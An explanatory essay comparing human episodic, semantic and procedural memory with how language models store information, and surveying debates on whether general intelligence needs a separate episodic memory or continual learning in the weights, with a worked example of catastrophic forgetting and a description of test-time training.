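# Episodic memory, test-time learning and continual learning as parts of general intelligence

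## Kinds of memory and learning in people and in language models

Episodic memory is lasting memory for a particular event, including when and where it happened, who took part and why. People form it after a single exposure. Test-time learning is improvement from experience a system gathers while in use, wherever it stores that experience. Continual learning is acquiring new knowledge and skills over a long sequence of experience without losing earlier ones. The first term comes from psychology and the other two from machine learning. All three now figure in debates about artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that can handle the range of intellectual work people can. Those debates mostly concern large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and carry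 out tasks.

Researchers disagree about which of these abilities the models lack, whether gaining one would bring the others, and whether general intelligence needs them all. Informal discussion often groups them together as "memory" or "learning on the job", and a person in a job does show all of them at once. Suppose a software engineer joins a project in January. In March the team meets to decide whether to drop an old file format, and keeps it because one customer's machines cannot read the new one. In November a colleague proposes deleting the code for the old format, and the engineer has to recall what the team decided and why. She also gets faster at her work, so a repair that took her two days in February takes an afternoon by autumn. She still has the database skills from her previous job, though she has hardly used them all year.

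### Memory in people

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person holds in mind for the task at hand. Finley (2025), in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, gives the usual figures of about four chunks, held for roughly 15 to 20 seconds unless the person keeps rehearsing them. A chunk is any group of items that a person can treat as one because of their meaning. While the engineer traces a bug, she holds the variable names she is tracking in working memory.

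Memories that last longer belong to long-term memory, which psychologists divide first by whether a person has conscious access to it. Procedural memory, the memory for skills, is unconscious. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, it builds slowly and only a change in behaviour reveals it, whereas conscious, or declarative, memory can form in one trial. The engineer's knack for guessing where a fault lies is at least partly procedural, since she could not fully explain it.

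Conscious long-term memory comes in two kinds, semantic and episodic. Both names go back to a conference in Pittsburgh in March 1971, which the psychologist Endel Tulving had helped to organise. Three of the papers, on how people understand language, used a new term, "semantic memory". Tulving recalled in 1987 that this did not sound like the memory psychologists had been studying since Hermann Ebbinghaus's work of 1885, so he needed a name for the kind they had been studying. In a 1972 chapter, he called it episodic memory. He got the word by dropping the prefix from "nonepisodic", which he had come across in a book by S. Munsat. He did not claim that the idea was original, since philosophers and students of memory disorders had said similar things before him.

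Renoult and Rugg trace the definitions in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. Tulving's 1972 chapter defined episodic memory in two ways, the simpler being memory for "personally experienced unique events". It described semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus", meaning organised knowledge of words and symbols, what they refer to, and the rules for handling them. Later work extended semantic memory to knowledge of the world in general, and the term now covers any general knowledge that isn't tied to the occasion of learning. The engineer's memory of the March meeting is episodic. She also has semantic knowledge that the project supports two file formats, though she may have no idea when she learned it or from whom.

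The distinction between the two kinds of memory is not sharp. Tulving held that they interact almost constantly, and that a person can sometimes use one to answer a question aimed at the other. In November, the engineer might infer that some customer still depends on the old format, and so give the right answer without remembering the meeting. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving recounts how he first defined the concept by materials and tasks, and how it later came to involve the self, subjective time and "autonoetic" consciousness, the awareness of having lived through the event oneself.

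A definition for machines can leave out that experience. *Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about AI agents (models that act over many steps with the help of tools), instead lists five properties of episodic memory: it lasts, the agent can reason about it explicitly, it can form after one exposure, it concerns a specific instance, and it includes context, such as when and why something happened. In the paper's comparison, only episodic memory has all five. Working memory lacks only durability, semantic memory has only durability and explicit reasoning, and procedural memory has only durability. The comparison is probably too strict about single exposures, since Renoult and Rugg cite experiments in which people learned new word meanings and concepts from one trial or a few. Episodic memory is therefore distinguished more by its tie to one occasion than by how quickly it forms.

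Consolidation is the gradual transfer of what someone learned from single events into general knowledge or skill. By autumn the engineer knows which parts of the program tend to break, though she has forgotten most of the individual breakages. Neuroscientists use the term more narrowly. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* describes a gradual reorganisation in which memories that at first depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, come to depend on the neocortex, its outer layer. Complementary learning systems theory, which pairs a fast learner with a slow one, builds on this account, but the account is disputed. In *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022) examined each premise of the standard version and found them all inadequate. The looser, functional sense of consolidation does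 not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

### Where a language model keeps information

A language model has three places for information, which *AI Meets Brain* (2025) lists as the model's parameters, its context window and external storage.

The parameters, or weights, of a neural network are numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use. They hold the model's general knowledge and skills, and they last as long as the model is kept. Changing them takes further training, which is awkward for small additions. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a user's birthday, for example, is hard to locate in the weights or delete from them, and that each new fact requires another round of fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples). Most deployed agents therefore store such facts outside the weights.

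The context window is the text a language model can attend to at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. The model can use information as soon as it appears there, even if it is mentioned only once. If a user shows the model three error reports in a company's house style, the fourth report it writes will probably follow that style. This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in its context window, with the weights unchanged. It is short-lived because the model keeps its intermediate results for the text in a cache, and *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that such caches usually serve a single session, while edits to the weights can last across sessions. *AI Meets Brain* treats the context window as the model's working memory. The comparison fits their function but not their size, since a window can hold book-length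 documents word for word and a person's working memory holds about four chunks.

External memory consists of notes, files or a database that a system writes to and reads back into its context window. The system can store something after seeing it once, and the entry stays until someone deletes it. But an entry affects the model's behaviour only when the system finds and loads it. The harness, which is the software around a model that manages its context, tools and notes, usually does the reading and writing. People also use external memory, in which Finley includes paper, computers and other people's heads.

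Test-time training does not fit neatly into this division. It uses the input a model is receiving to update some of the model's weights, which normally stay fixed during use. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accommodates such mixtures by classifying stores by when they can change (only in training, or also in use) and how long their contents go on influencing the model. Its use of "long-term" can mislead readers from psychology, because it covers some networks that compress a very long input into a running summary of fixed size, even where that summary would not outlast the session.

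In *Position* (not the other paper with that word in its title), Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) describe in-weight learning as the counterpart of in-context learning. They also describe a machine version of consolidation, in which the system replays its stored experiences during quiet periods and trains the core model on them.

The table pairs kinds of human memory with their closest counterparts in a language model. The matches are rough, and it is disputed whether a file of notes counts as episodic memory.

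| Kind of memory | What is kept | Exposures needed | How long it lasts in people | Nearest place in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | A few items for the task at hand | One | 15–20 seconds without rehearsal | Context window, usually for one session |
| Episodic | One event, with when, where, who and why | One | Up to a lifetime, though much of it fades | Context window during a session; external memory afterwards |
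| Semantic | Facts and concepts, without the occasion of learning | Usually several, sometimes one | Up to a lifetime | Weights; also reference documents in external memory |
| Procedural | Skills | Many | Up to a lifetime | Weights; for one session, in-context learning |

### Why the three abilities are different

An episodic memory is a memory of one event that its owner can recall and reason about. A memory can be episodic whether or not it makes its owner better at anything.

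"Test-time" refers only to when the learning happens. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, use "test-time learning" to mean a model's capacity to improve through its own experience during use, whether the improvement is stored in the context or in the weights. This differs from spending more computation on one answer, and *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews test-time compute and test-time adaptation under separate headings. A model that works on a problem for ten minutes instead of one may answer better, but it will start the next problem no better off unless something carries over. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a method in which a model adjusts its parameters to the unlabelled inputs it meets. The broad sense is better for comparison with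 people, because we judge whether an employee has improved without asking where the improvement is stored.

In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) define continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream of data whose character changes over time, with the requirement that new learning should not overwrite old. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network's weights are trained on new material. Two papers, from 1989 and 1990, first demonstrated it in simple networks. Training on a second task moves the weights to values that give low error on that task, and these are likely to differ from the values that suited the first. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity. Methods that protect old knowledge often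 make a network worse at acquiring new knowledge, a trade-off researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma.

Each ability can occur without the other two. For example, an agent's harness might file every conversation by date and participants and let the agent search them all. If someone asks in November about the March meeting, the agent finds the entry and reports the decision and the reason for it. This gives the agent the content of an episodic memory and access to it. But if the agent does nothing else with its files, it takes as long to do its hundredth repair as its first.

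Wang and colleagues give an example of a model using a skill without a record of the events that taught it. They had three models from 2024 play five rounds of Twenty Questions and then write themselves a strategy. The record of the five games ran to about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the strategy averaged 243. With the strategy in the context window, scores rose by 4 to 6 per cent. The gain is small and the models are old, but the experiment separates the skill from the events well, because in the next game the model had the strategy but no transcript of the earlier games. Similarly, patients with amnesia can gain a skill without remembering the practice. The model's improvement is lost when the context window is cleared.

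In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built something close to pure continual learning. They trained models on the first of 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and then updated them with each later month in turn. The snapshots ran from May 2013 to July 2024. When an update used only new pages, the models forgot much of what they had learned from the older months. Replay, which means mixing old data into the new, largely prevented this. One version used new pages for half of each month's training and spread the other half over all the earlier months. The best recipe nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Such a model keeps up with the web for a decade, but it learns only in training, between periods of use, and nothing in the procedure gives it a record of any occasion when it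 read something. Li and colleagues did not test for such a record, and mainly measured how well the models predicted unseen text from each period.

The amount of forgetting depends on the data. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that five of six models trained further on text from after their original cutoff date also became more accurate on questions about the time before it. The paper notes that new web crawls overlap heavily with old ones, and this overlap may partly substitute for deliberate replay.

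### The engineer's year, with a model in her place

A language model doing the engineer's job would need a way to provide each of her abilities. The March decision could go into a note, but the model or someone else would have to write down the reason in March, before anyone knows that it will matter, and a search in November would have to find the note from a question that may share few words with it. The model could get faster through in-context learning, but it would lose that speed when the session ends unless written strategies or changed weights preserve it. The old database skills are safe in the weights as long as these stay fixed, but the model could lose them if the company trains it every week only on the project's own code.

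Her job also lasts a year, while researchers usually describe what AI systems can do in terms of much shorter tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, however long the system itself runs. A four-hour horizon at the 50 per cent rate means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

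## The case that episodic memory is a separate missing part

In the October 2023 podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, which parts of human cognition benchmarks failed to measure at the time. Legg gave two examples, understanding streaming video and episodic memory. He said that language models did not really have episodic memory and that developers kept lengthening context windows to compensate.

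Legg argued that language models learn at two speeds and "miss something in the middle". A model learns immediately from whatever is in its context window, and slowly from trillions of tokens while developers train its weights. He compared the context window to working memory and the weights to the synapses of the cortex. People also have the hippocampus, which learns specific things very rapidly and retains them after they have left working memory. One of his examples was remembering someone's name the day after hearing it. The missing memory would form as quickly as a change in the context window and last beyond the session.

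Legg also expected a separate mechanism, because he considered remembering a name and finding deep patterns in a lifetime of experience to be different optimisation problems. Remembering a name requires reproducing one item exactly, whereas finding patterns requires being right on average over many cases, including new ones, so no single case should count for much. Legg thought one system could conceivably do both, but that it made sense to do them differently, as the brain does. He therefore expected the fix to come from a change in how models are built, not from greater scale, and saw no fundamental barrier to it.

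Two years later, in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), he named continual learning as a weakness of current systems. He gave the example of a new employee, who need not know everything on the first day but has to learn the job over time. As a possible remedy, he suggested that new information might go into a retrieval system, "episodic memory, if you like", and that further processes might then train it back into the underlying model. Episodic memory, which he had described in 2023 as a gap itself, was now also part of a possible way to close another gap, the failure to keep learning. Legg still saw no fundamental blockers. In September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he thought it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, but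 he kept to his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of a "minimal" version by 2028.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, thinks AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, and he lists continual learning and better memory as separate candidates (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*).

### Complementary learning systems

Legg's reasoning closely follows complementary learning systems theory, which seeks to explain why the brain has both a fast learner and a slow one. DeepMind's support for the theory is not independent, since Hassabis and his colleague Dharshan Kumaran helped write its 2016 revision. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed the original version in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) to explain why damage to the hippocampus and the regions around it disrupts recent memories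 but leaves remote ones largely intact.

McClelland and his co-authors proposed that the brain first stores an event through large changes to connections in the hippocampal system. Connections in the neocortex also change, but too slightly for anyone to recall the event from them. Later, when the person thinks about the event, rests or sleeps, the hippocampal system brings back the original pattern of activity in the neocortex, and each replay changes the neocortical connections a little more. After enough replays, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampal system, so they described the hippocampal system as the neocortex's teacher as well as a store.

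The neocortex retains what the replays have in common. In their example, someone watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon on live television at a family reunion for a grandfather's 70th birthday. If the landing later comes to mind in many different settings but the reunion does not, the neocortex will retain Armstrong's words but not the birthday. The person then knows a fact but has no memory of the occasion, like the software engineer with her project's two file formats. Slow learning can preserve an occasion only if the replays keep including it.

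McClelland and colleagues used artificial neural networks to explain why the brain doesn't store memories in the neocortex straight away, given that they end up there anyway, and why the transfer can take 15 years or more. They repeated a simulation by David Rumelhart in which a network learned simple propositions about eight plants and animals, for example that a robin can fly. The network went through the set 500 times, adjusting its weights slightly after each proposition. The training didn't specify how the network should represent a robin or a canary internally, but it came to represent similar things in similar ways. Such a network can apply to robins much of what it learned from other birds. To find this shared structure, it needs to train on examples of different things mixed together and change its weights only slightly after each one. McClelland and colleagues call this interleaved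 learning.

An animal sometimes has to act on a single experience. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole. It should avoid the place from then on, without needing more encounters. A network that learns slowly cannot learn this from one encounter. Making large weight changes to learn it at once risks catastrophic forgetting of what the network knows about other, less threatening animals.

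### How one new item damages an old one

A memory with only two weights is enough to show this damage. To look something up, we present a key, which is a pair of numbers. The memory multiplies each number by the corresponding weight and returns the sum. Training on an item changes the weights by this rule:

change in weights = step size × (correct value − returned value) × key

Both keys below have length 1, so a step size of 1, or a full step, removes the whole error at once.

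We begin with weights of (0, 0) and store the value 1 under the key (1, 0). One full step makes the weights (1, 0), and the memory now returns 1 for that key. We then add a new item with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the correct value 0. The memory at first returns 0.6 for it, because the two keys overlap. The error is −0.6, so a full step adds −0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), or (−0.36, −0.48), and the weights become (0.64, −0.48). The memory now returns the correct value for the new item, since 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0, but the value it returns for the old item has fallen from 1 to 0.64. The loss of 0.36 is the size of the error on the new item multiplied by the overlap between the keys, 0.6 × 0.6.

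The memory can store both items, because weights of (1, −0.75) return exactly 1 and 0. The update missed those weights because it used only the new item. Smaller steps alone do not fix this. If we train only on the new item in steps a tenth as large, every step moves the weights in the same direction, and they still end at (0.64, −0.48).

The solution is to replay the old item after each small step. Recall of the old item then never drops below 0.85, and after about 80 rounds both answers are within about 0.01 of the correct values. But this slows learning. After a single small step, the memory returns 0.54 for the new item, hardly better than the 0.6 it returned before any training.

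| Training on the new item | Old item (should be 1) | New item (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.6 |
| One full step | 0.64 | 0 |
| One step a tenth as large | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Many small steps without replay | 0.64 | 0 |
| About 80 small steps, each followed by a replay of the old item | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With only two items, alternating full steps would also reach the right weights eventually, after the initial fall to 0.64. Small steps matter more when there are many items and each is a noisy sample of the world. Kumaran and colleagues explain that a small step size in effect averages over more experiences, so the network gets a better estimate of what is generally true. In a network with many layers, the best setting for each connection also depends on all the others, so the early training signal is weak and noisy.

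Choosing keys that do not overlap also protects the old item. If the new key were (0, 1), a full step could store any value under it without changing the old item. Kumaran and colleagues think the hippocampus does something similar, which they call pattern separation. The dentate gyrus, one of its subregions, helps select a distinct pattern of activity for each experience, even when experiences are similar. Stronger connections within each pattern then let part of it, such as the sight of the watering hole, bring back the rest, including the lion.

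Separating items also prevents the memory from generalising between them. The memory returned 0.6 for the key (0.6, 0.8) before any training on it, because that key overlaps with the old item's key. The output was wrong, but a system that generalises has to predict from similar items, and many of those predictions are right. With the key (0, 1), the memory would have returned 0 whatever it had learned about the old item. The overlap that allows a memory to generalise also exposes it to interference, and this tension is behind Legg's remark about different optimisation problems.

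### How well the theory supports the argument

The evidence for replay in the brain comes mainly from rodents. When a rat rests or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus that fired in sequence as it followed a route fire in that order again, about 20 times faster. One event can be replayed many times in a single sleep. Kumaran and colleagues also cite experiments in which rats consolidated memories much less well when researchers disrupted the bursts of activity that carry these replays.

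Other evidence comes from the timing of brain damage. In two rat experiments that McClelland and colleagues review, animals whose hippocampal system was damaged within a day of an experience later performed no better than chance. Animals damaged later did much better, which fading alone would not explain, since their memories were older at the time of the damage. It is harder to determine whether human memories of events ever become fully independent of the hippocampus, and Moscovitch and Gilboa's criticism of the standard account of consolidation applies to this claim.

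The 2016 revision made the division less sharp. Kumaran and colleagues accepted evidence that the hippocampus supports some generalisation, which they explained by stored traces reactivating one another. They also accepted that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned. So an experienced engineer might learn a new kind of bug almost at once if it resembles familiar ones. The hard case is an arbitrary fact from one occasion, such as which customer could not read the new file format, because she can't infer it from what she already knows.

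According to the revision's abstract, the theory holds that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems". The two-weight memory supports a weaker claim, that a store with overlapping keys cannot, with this learning rule, fit a conflicting item in one step and leave the old one intact. It does not show what the additional store has to be. An ordinary file also keeps its entries separate, so adding one does not alter the others. Legg's expectation of a new architecture therefore needs a further reason to think that files are not good enough.

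Replay can also help a system that has no episodic memory to consult. Kumaran told R&D World that the theory inspired parts of the DeepMind networks that reached human-level scores in games such as Space Invaders. These networks stored recent play in a buffer and replayed it in interleaved order, so that no single run of experience dominated the learning. The buffer was used only for training, so a finished network chose its moves from its weights and could not look up an earlier game.

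### A design for language-model agents

Pink and colleagues give a reason to doubt that existing stores are good enough. They consider an agent that helps maintain a project like the Linux operating system, which has run for decades and has over 40 million lines of code and many past comments and feature requests. As the project's history grew, the agent would have to keep performing as well without using more computation per token. In February 2025 they assessed the main ways of giving language models memory against their five properties of episodic memory.

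Cache compression and state-space models reduce the memory and computation that long inputs require by keeping a smaller record of them. Text retrieval stores passages in a database and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Graph retrieval also stores links between items. Efficient fine-tuning adjusts only a small number of parameters. Knowledge editing changes the particular weights that affect one fact. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a piece of text were in its context window when it is not.

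| Method | Lasts | Open to explicit reasoning | Forms after one exposure | Specific to an instance | Includes context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache compression and state-space models (context window) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text retrieval (external memory) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Graph retrieval (external memory) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Efficient fine-tuning (weights) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
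| Knowledge editing (weights) | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No |
| Context distillation (weights) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

No method has all five properties, but some of the entries are debatable. Pink and colleagues say that researchers typically do not test whether external memory learns from one exposure, which partly explains why they rate it "unclear". But a system that files a customer's complaint has plainly stored it after one exposure. Their entry for knowledge editing also seems to conflict with their text, where they say that such methods learn from a single instance.

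Their argument about context is stronger. A typical retrieval database holds passages with little record of when or how the agent came by them, so those circumstances are lost unless the passage mentions them. A designer can add fields for the date or the user's personality, as in one chat system they cite, but has to guess which details will matter later, such as the reason for the March decision. This is a real weakness in the stores they reviewed, though better note-taking might repair it.

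The paper proposes a cycle of encoding, retrieval and consolidation. In encoding, the agent moves material from its context window to an external store and divides it into episodes. The paper cites evidence that language models divide text into events much as people do, and other work that groups material by how poorly the model predicted it. In retrieval, the agent selects episodes and puts them back into its context window, where it can reason about them. In consolidation, it periodically trains its weights on what it has stored. The first two stages would let the engineer's replacement recall the March decision, and consolidation would turn a year of separate repairs into a sense of where the program tends to break.

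Consolidation is also their main reply to people who think longer context windows or larger external stores will be enough. Nobody knows in advance how far back the relevant information will lie, so the system must either keep everything in context, which becomes too expensive, or compress it, which may lose the crucial detail. An external store also keeps growing, and eventually the system has to delete things. Consolidation lets the agent learn from an episode before forgetting it. This argument is mostly about cost, so it will weaken if storage and long contexts become much cheaper.

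Consolidation is also the least settled stage. Pink and colleagues leave open when it should happen and how to compress many episodes into abstract knowledge without losing earlier skills. They report that repeated edits to a model's weights interfere with one another and cause catastrophic forgetting, much as the new item damaged the old one in the two-weight memory. Their scheme therefore still has to solve continual learning during consolidation. They call episodic memory "the missing piece" in their title, but it is separate only in having a distinct function, and in their design it works together with gradual learning in the weights.

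In the same month, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction in *Towards Life Span Cognitive Systems*, which discusses agents that live in an environment for years. They say such an agent must condense its experiences and merge them with what it already has, and must also accurately recall particular events from long ago. These requirements conflict, because condensing an experience discards detail that may be needed later. They sort methods by how much storage each needs, beyond the model's weights, as experience accumulates. Putting everything into the weights needs no extra storage, some compressed memories stay at a fixed size, and a full text record grows in proportion to the experience. They argue that none of these is sufficient alone and propose a combination, which they describe as a conjecture. The fact that two groups reached the same division is some evidence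 that it is a natural one, but neither group built the combined system and showed that it works.

### Whether the gap is only sample efficiency

Patel asked Legg whether what he called episodic memory was just sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given number of examples. Models train on trillions of tokens, far more than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime. If models fall short of people only in sample efficiency, better training methods might close the gap, and models would not need another kind of memory.

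Legg replied that episodic memory is closely related to sample efficiency, and is one of the reasons people can learn from so few examples. He added that language models already have a certain kind of sample efficiency, because anything in the context window changes their behaviour immediately. He said there are several kinds of learning, and that existing systems have some but not others.

On this view, sample efficiency is a result and episodic memory is one of its causes. The distinction is useful because two systems could need equally few examples for different reasons. One might extract a general rule from ten repairs and keep nothing else, while the other keeps a record of all ten and consults the closest match. Both would perform equally well after the same number of repairs, but only the second could retrieve the details of a particular repair.

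The engineer's question in November is of this kind. The meeting happened once, so there will be no more examples of it, and no general rule about meetings would explain why this team kept the old format. Greater sample efficiency on repairs would not help her replacement answer the question. The objection does work against anyone who treats the amount of training data as proof that episodic memory is missing, since a model could need that much data for other reasons.

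A model could also have episodic memory with no separate part for it if someone found a way for its weights to absorb a single event and its circumstances without damaging older knowledge. Legg allowed for this in 2023 when he said that one system might conceivably do both jobs.

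## The case that what is missing is learning in the weights

Other researchers and commentators think that memory and continual learning are largely one problem, and that the solution is to let experience change the network's weights rather than to add a separate store of events. On this view, notes and long prompts only compensate for weights that stay fixed once a model is in use.

### Learning on the job

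Patel, who had asked Legg about sample efficiency in 2023, argued for learning on the job in a June 2025 essay on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had probably spent over 100 hours building small language model tools to tidy his podcast transcripts, choose clips and help him write. He rated the results five out of ten, and his main complaint was that the tools never got better. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about his audience and his taste, but he had no way to help a model improve like this through general feedback.

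Patel compares repeatedly rewriting a model's prompt to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Patel also reports that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. So his complaint is mostly that the learning doesn't last. Another of his examples supports his case less well. Claude Code, a coding agent, summarises a long session to free up space, and afterwards it would often reverse an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. The missing reason is a detail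 of a single decision, like why the software engineer's team kept the old file format, and a fuller record would have preserved it. The editors' feel for an audience is better evidence that notes are not enough.

The essay treats "continual learning" and "test time training" as the same thing. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He later wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he expected gradual progress, with early versions that count as continual learning but take perhaps another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level.

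Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that existing methods could go further than Patel thought. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning (training by reward). Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considered these differences of degree. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably fix the podcast tools, and that something other than learning holds models back on most useful tasks. He questioned the need for a new mechanism, but his fix for the podcast tools would still change the weights.

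### A world too large to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They make a more general argument in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, not least because it contains many other agents. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations. The most useful approximation depends on the part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to learn again when it moves or its surroundings change.

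More training in advance does not remove this need. Sutton also rejects synthetic data as a solution, because any program that generates it describes a tiny world compared with the real one. Javed gives the example of a drone that has to navigate by echolocation. Human experts would first have to work out what data to generate, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need them. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulation to match real driving, and he wants the agent to do that itself.

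The hypothesis supports the claim that an agent must keep adapting, but it does not by itself show that the agent's weights must change. Javed accepts that new context changes a model's state and that the model uses this state in its next prediction. His best argument that this is not enough comes from people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where the body is. At first they cannot walk, because their way of walking depends on that sense. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Information alone would not help them much, because they have to rebuild the skill itself. The example is persuasive for movement, but it is less clear how much of an office job is like that, since many changes at work reach people as written instructions.

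Javed accepts one commercial product as continual learning, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor. The company behind Cursor updates the model's weights on batches of data from many users, so a user who wants to teach it something specific has to compete with everyone else in the batch. Javed wants each person's copy to learn from that person alone, which is harder because a naive update on one example damages what the model has already learned.

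Sutton says that this forgetting is "totally curable", and his cure has two parts. Each weight gets its own learned step size, so most weights barely move when a new example arrives, which protects old knowledge. To help the network go on learning, the system also keeps adding units with random weights and retains those that prove useful in further training. Sutton and colleagues published an algorithm for this second part, continual backprop, in *Nature*. Javed says that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use these methods. For large models the cure is still a research plan, which Sutton hopes to carry out in the next couple of years.

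### Knowledge that belongs to one company

Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, make a practical case for learning in the weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin calls memory and continual learning "two sides of the same coin" because both require a model to take in new things and hold them deeply in its weights. Engram sells this kind of learning as a service, and Sequoia, which hosted the founders, is a venture capital firm, so their performance claims need independent tests.

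One reason they give is that an agent that relies on files has to search and reread them for every question, even when colleagues asked the same thing an hour earlier. Biderman claims that a model trained on a team's material can sometimes answer in 100 tokens where the best frontier model would use 100,000. He also argues that the hard part of retrieval is knowing what to look for. Lin adds that someone who knows a company well will connect a colleague's project with related work that nobody asked about, and she thinks such associations can only form in the weights. That claim is too strong, since a model can connect two documents that are both in its context window. But both documents have to be in the window first, and a search for one may never turn up the other.

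Engram trains a separate adapter for each team, a relatively small set of weights added to a general model whose original weights can stay fixed. It turns the team's documents, conversations and feedback into training examples and updates the adapter as more arrive. Biderman and Lin still expect models to use notes and search tools. They have no general rule for what belongs in the weights, and Biderman calls this an unsolved problem. For example, he would write down last year's hotel room number but memorise the password to his home.

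Hassabis also wants models to learn in their weights. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that a good assistant needs something deeper than a user's data in the context window, ideally a method that changes the model over time, and that nobody had worked out how to do this. In an April interview at Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), he agreed with his host that putting everything into the context window is like using duct tape. Even with a perfect store of tens of millions of tokens, finding what matters for the decision at hand would still take work. He said that agents can't complete whole tasks because, without continual learning, they adapt poorly to the setting they work in.

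It is less clear that Hassabis thinks memory and continual learning are the same problem. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a forum post from December 2025, reports that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" interchangeably with continual learning. That is one listener's impression, and Hassabis listed the two separately in both 2026 interviews. Like Biderman and Lin, he wants the weights to change, but he may well think a better memory system is needed too.

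### Training on the text as it arrives

Test-time training is the most direct way to let experience change a network during use. The model treats the text it is reading as training data:

1. It predicts the next token.
2. It compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The loss is high if the model had given that token a low probability.
3. It calculates the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly.
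4. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

If W(t) stands for the weights after step t, the rule is:

W(t) = W(t−1) − step size × gradient of the loss at W(t−1)

Suppose a report keeps mentioning a customer called Halvorsen, and the model gives that name a probability of 1 per cent after the word "customer". The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, is about 4.6. If the weight update raises the probability to 5 per cent, the loss at the next mention falls to about 3.0. The model can now predict the name better even when the earlier page is no longer in its context.

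Earlier test-time training layers applied this idea inside the network. Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token in a cache that grows with the text. A test-time training layer instead contains a small network and trains it, token by token, to return each value when given its key. If the small network is linear, it learns by the same rule as the two-weight memory and can suffer the same interference. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, is similar. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising appears, while the main model stays fixed. In these designs, the updates are specific to the text the model is reading and are lost when the session ends unless someone saves them.

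In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained part of the network directly on predicting the next token instead of on matching keys to values. They first compared the methods in models with 760 million parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens. The loss was 2.827 for a standard transformer, 2.818 with the earlier kind of layer and 2.805 with theirs. These gains are small, but larger than the differences of about 0.001 that they treat as noise.

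The starting weights mattered. An older method trains a model in the usual way and begins updating it only in use, so its weights haven't been prepared for the updates. In a toy model without attention, this was only slightly better than no updating. Tandon and colleagues instead let the model update itself on a text during training, measure its loss along the way, and adjust the starting weights to lower that loss. With this preparation, the toy model did almost as well as one with full attention.

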